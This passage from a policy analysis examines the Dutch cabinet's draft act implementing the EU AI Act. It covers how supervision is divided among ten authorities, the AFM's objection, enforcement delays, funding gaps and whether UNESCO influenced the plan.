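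The draft covers supervision and enforcement. *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the cabinet chose not to add requirements for AI systems beyond those in the Act. The cabinet also chose to divide the work among existing authorities rather than create a new AI authority.

### What the supervisors advised

The cabinet started from joint advice by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), which had consulted the other supervisors. The two agencies sent ministers a first version in November 2023 and a second in May 2024. Both are annexes to the final version, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024).

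Five authorities already check regulated products such as toys and lifts, and the advisers recommended that they also check the AI inside them. The other high-risk uses were harder to assign, because they range from education to border control and mostly fall outside the remit of those five. For these uses, the supervisors considered appointing either the inspectorate closest to each field or a single authority for many fields, which would draw on the inspectorates' knowledge.

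The advisers proposed a single authority, the AP, for most of these uses. The Education Inspectorate, for example, knows how schools use software, but a supervisor under the AI Act must also deal with developers, importers and distributors that may have no other connection with education. It must be able to take a system off the market and judge risks to fundamental rights ranging from privacy to equal treatment. Giving this job to every inspectorate would have stretched their mandates and forced each to build its own AI expertise. The AP already coordinated oversight of algorithms and dealt with IT suppliers under data protection law.

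The AP therefore helped write advice that gave the AP the largest role, but the Inspectieraad, in which the government's inspectorates work together, approved all three versions. The AI Act also requires the supervisor for law enforcement and migration to be a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions.

### The division of tasks

The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) proposed ten market surveillance authorities in a letter to parliament on behalf of the cabinet, and wrote that it had adopted most of the advice it had received. The European Commission remains responsible for general-purpose models.

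| What the AI Act covers | Proposed Dutch supervisor |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | AP; for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) |
| Transparency duties | AP; for financial institutions, the AFM and the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) |
| High-risk uses in biometrics, education, work, public services, emergency services, law enforcement, migration and elections | AP |
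| Credit scoring and the pricing of health and life insurance | AFM and DNB; outside financial services, the AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT) |
| Courts | Procurator General at the Supreme Court; president of the Council of State's administrative law division |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | RDI, ILT, the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ), the Labour Authority (NLA) or the food and product safety authority (NVWA) |

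Loyens & Loeff and an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird on Conventus Law both count eight authorities, apparently leaving out the two judicial officers. The cabinet departed most clearly from the advice on the courts. The AP and the RDI had proposed the AP as supervisor there, while noting that supervision must not undermine judicial independence, but the cabinet kept oversight within the judiciary.

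In dividing up supervision, the cabinet wanted organisations to deal with supervisors they already know. Where no existing supervisor was a good match, it preferred to put the areas under one authority, to limit fragmentation and build up knowledge in one place.

The RDI would be the single contact point for the European Commission and for anyone in the Netherlands with a question about supervision. It and the AP would jointly coordinate supervision, promoting a consistent reading of the Act and helping supervisors investigate together. In their advice, they also recommended that the RDI provide specialist AI knowledge to product inspectors and take up cases that span more than one inspector's remit.

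Inside the AP, supervision of the AI Act would be independent of data protection work and equal to it in rank. One board member would represent AI Act supervision, and the AP could make no decisions about it without that member's consent. In May 2024, the AP explained that it wanted the task to be recognisably separate because the AI Act follows the methods of product safety law, which differ from those of data protection. The drawback is that a company whose system breaks both sets of rules may have to deal with two parts of the same authority.

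### Four systems under the plan

If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, the AP would supervise both the employer and the software's developer, because employment is a high-risk area. The Labour Authority would keep its existing powers over the employer and could pass on what it sees in workplaces. The developer may assess for itself whether the software meets the Act's requirements, because biometrics is the only high-risk use outside regulated products that can require an outside assessor. An AP investigation might therefore be the first independent check of the software.

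The Act assigns AI that is directly connected with financial services to the authorities that already oversee those services, so a bank's credit scoring system falls to the financial supervisors. The cabinet's letter names the AFM and DNB together. The AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), its assessment of whether it could carry out the draft act, specifies that DNB would supervise a bank's scoring system and the AFM that of a lender it has licensed. If a company outside the financial sector scored its customers' creditworthiness, the AP would be responsible.

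The manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI to help diagnose disease would answer to the IGJ, which already oversees medical devices, for both the device and the AI in it. Such a device is high-risk only if medical device law already requires an outside body to assess it. A high-risk device, unlike the hiring software, would therefore be examined by someone other than its maker before it reached the market.

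AI that helps to keep the electricity grid safe falls under critical infrastructure. The cabinet's table lists only "RDI or ILT" for this category, depending on the domain. Under the more detailed advice of May 2024, the RDI would usually supervise electricity, gas, heating and digital infrastructure, and the ILT road traffic and water. Each would keep to the sectors it knows and consult the other in borderline cases. The advisers also warned that the AI Act defines critical infrastructure differently from other EU laws. Some AI in infrastructure that those laws treat as critical will therefore not have to meet the high-risk requirements.

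### Are ten supervisors too many?

Members of five parties put written questions to the state secretary in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The liberal VVD complained that the cabinet had described how it would spread supervision but not why. The Christian democratic CDA feared fragmentation and asked how citizens and companies would know which supervisor to approach. The right-wing JA21 asked who would lead when powers overlap.

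In its complaint, the VVD overlooks how little choice the cabinet had. By default, the Act leaves regulated products and financial institutions to their existing supervisors, which make up seven of the ten. A member state may depart from this if it gives reasons, but the cabinet saw no reason to. Having fewer supervisors would also have created new overlaps. A toy maker, for instance, would have answered to one authority for the toy and another for the AI inside it. The single contact point partly answers the CDA, since people could at least go to the RDI first.

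JA21's question is harder to answer. According to Loyens & Loeff, the draft requires the authorities to agree on protocols for sharing information and interpreting the Act consistently. But the coordinators would have no evident power to overrule another supervisor. In their first advice, the AP and the RDI wrote that coordination must leave each supervisor with final responsibility for its own tasks.

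Their examples show how disputes could arise. The Labour Authority supervises machines for professional use. If the AI in such a machine fails and makes food unsafe, the food authority has an interest too, and the advisers could not yet say which of the two would be responsible. In another example, nearly all secondary schools use one system to assess pupils, and the system turns out to be possibly discriminatory. The market surveillance authority could restrict its use until the maker had repaired it, but schools would suddenly have to do without it, so the authority would need to agree with the Education Inspectorate on how to intervene without disrupting teaching. The advisers want the supervisors to settle these conflicts in an agreement among themselves. That respects the supervisors' independence, but JA21's question will remain unanswered until they have written the agreement.

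### The AFM's objection

The AFM supports much of the draft but objects to how it divides powers between the AFM and DNB. In Dutch financial supervision, the AFM oversees how firms treat their customers, and DNB oversees whether firms are financially sound. The draft departs from this division by having DNB supervise banks' high-risk AI systems, although the AI Act is meant to protect individuals, which is the AFM's role. The AFM wants both authorities to supervise the bans and the high-risk rules, each from its own perspective.

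The AFM also gives practical reasons. It would check whether a bank's chatbot tells customers they are talking to a machine, but DNB might have to deal with a violation caused by the AI system itself. Two supervisors would also apply the same credit scoring rules to different lenders and might interpret them differently.

The second problem is real, but the AFM's solution would put two supervisors on a single bank's scoring system, where the draft puts one. The AFM also has an obvious interest in a larger role. The joint advice of 2024 argues that the same supervisors should apply financial law and the AI Act, but does not specify how the AFM and DNB should divide the work. Whichever division parliament chooses, the two will need a common interpretation, and the AFM expects to need an additional cooperation protocol with DNB for this.

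### The delay and its consequences

On 16 March 2026, the AP urged the new government to speed up, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The cabinet published its plan five weeks later, more than 17 months after the final advice. In its letter to parliament, the cabinet wrote that it had chosen to design the system carefully and accepted that the act would probably be late.

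The cabinet also expected the EU to postpone some of the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed the AI omnibus, a set of amendments meant to make compliance easier. By June 2026 there was a provisional agreement, which the AFM took into account in its assessment. The main dates were then:

- 2 February 2025 for the bans and for the duty to make sure that staff understand AI well enough;
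- 2 August 2026 for the transparency duties;
- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk rules on credit scoring and insurance, which the provisional agreement had postponed.

The postponement gives the Netherlands time to appoint supervisors before those high-risk rules apply. It does not help with the bans, which took effect more than a year before the cabinet published its draft. In May 2024, the AP and the RDI had already called choosing a supervisor for the bans particularly urgent. The postponement does not help with the transparency duties either. *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the European Commission began enforcing the Act on the day those duties took effect.

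Until the implementation act is in force, the ten authorities have no formal task or powers under the AI Act, so they cannot use it to fine companies, order them to correct a system, suspend a system's use or have a system withdrawn from the market. The AFM notes that it cannot supervise even the rules that already apply until the government formally designates it. Companies must still obey those rules, because the AI Act is directly applicable.

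Supervisors can use their existing powers in the meantime. The AP can act against unlawful processing of personal data, the consumer authority ACM against algorithms that mislead consumers, and the RDI against algorithms that threaten the stability of telecom networks. These powers only partly overlap with the AI Act. For example, a supplier might sell municipalities a chatbot that handles personal data properly but does not tell citizens that it is a machine. The AP might be unable to intervene under data protection law, and the ACM might also be unable to act because a citizen asking about a parking permit is not obviously a consumer.

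Even after the draft becomes law, the AFM may be unable to publish its warnings, measures or sanctions. Loyens & Loeff lists public warnings among the supervisors' future powers, but the AFM finds no rules in the draft that would let it publish any of these. It wants parliament to add this power, which it considers highly effective under existing financial law.

### Who will pay?

Public consultation on the draft closed on 1 June 2026. The cabinet then still had to revise the bill, obtain the advice of the Council of State and find the money. The government can submit the bill to the Tweede Kamer only when it is fully funded, and the Tweede Kamer must approve it before the Senate can. Funding also affects how well supervision works once the act is in place.

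In April, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy left open whether supervisors would receive extra money or have to shift resources from other work. The left-wing party PRO thought it unrealistic to expect no substantial extra costs. It pointed out that the AP had repeatedly asked for more money for its existing tasks, and feared that the AP would have to choose between those and its new ones.

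The AFM's experience suggests that early estimates may be too low. It had budgeted for four full-time positions for the AI Act, but would have to cover about 6,600 firms with an AFM licence and some 340 licensed by DNB, though not all of them use AI in ways the Act regulates. After a few exploratory investigations, the AFM concluded that it had underestimated the work, and it plans to review its needs in the third quarter of 2027. It expects to cover the extra staff costs within its current budget framework, which runs to 2028. It could not yet estimate the cost of the IT it needs, including a system for reporting serious incidents.

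In November 2026, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the cabinet's new vision on AI included only one amount, €120 million for Dutch participation in a European AI project. On 17 November, the members of parliament El Boujdaini, Kathmann and Zwinkels proposed a motion on supervision, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (El Boujdaini and Kathmann, 2026). It states that the government had not yet reserved any money for supervision from 2028 onwards, although the AI Act obliges member states to give supervisors adequate resources. It asks the government to work out what supervision requires and to report back before the spring budget memorandum of 2027. If the motion is right about the money, the bill had probably not yet met the cabinet's own condition for submission.

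### Did UNESCO influence the plan?

The cabinet credits the advice of the AP and the RDI. Neither the cabinet's letter nor any of the three versions of the advice mentions UNESCO, its Recommendation or the readiness assessment.

The dates also suggest that UNESCO's work had no large influence on the division of tasks. The AP and the RDI sent their first advice on 7 November 2023, about a month after UNESCO launched its supervision project and before the European Commission began supporting it. In it, they already proposed that product supervisors keep supervising their own fields and that the AP and the RDI coordinate. The final version followed in November 2024, before UNESCO published either the readiness report or the experts' essays on supervision.

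The AI Act and the existing division of Dutch supervision are enough to explain the plan. RDI staff may have drawn on what they learned in UNESCO's project, since the RDI was a partner in it while co-writing the advice, but no document shows that they did. On some points the cabinet proposes less than UNESCO's experts did. Its sandbox would offer companies legal and technical advice but no data or technical infrastructure, and the draft leaves out Zandermann's proposal to require them to send supervisors operating data regularly.
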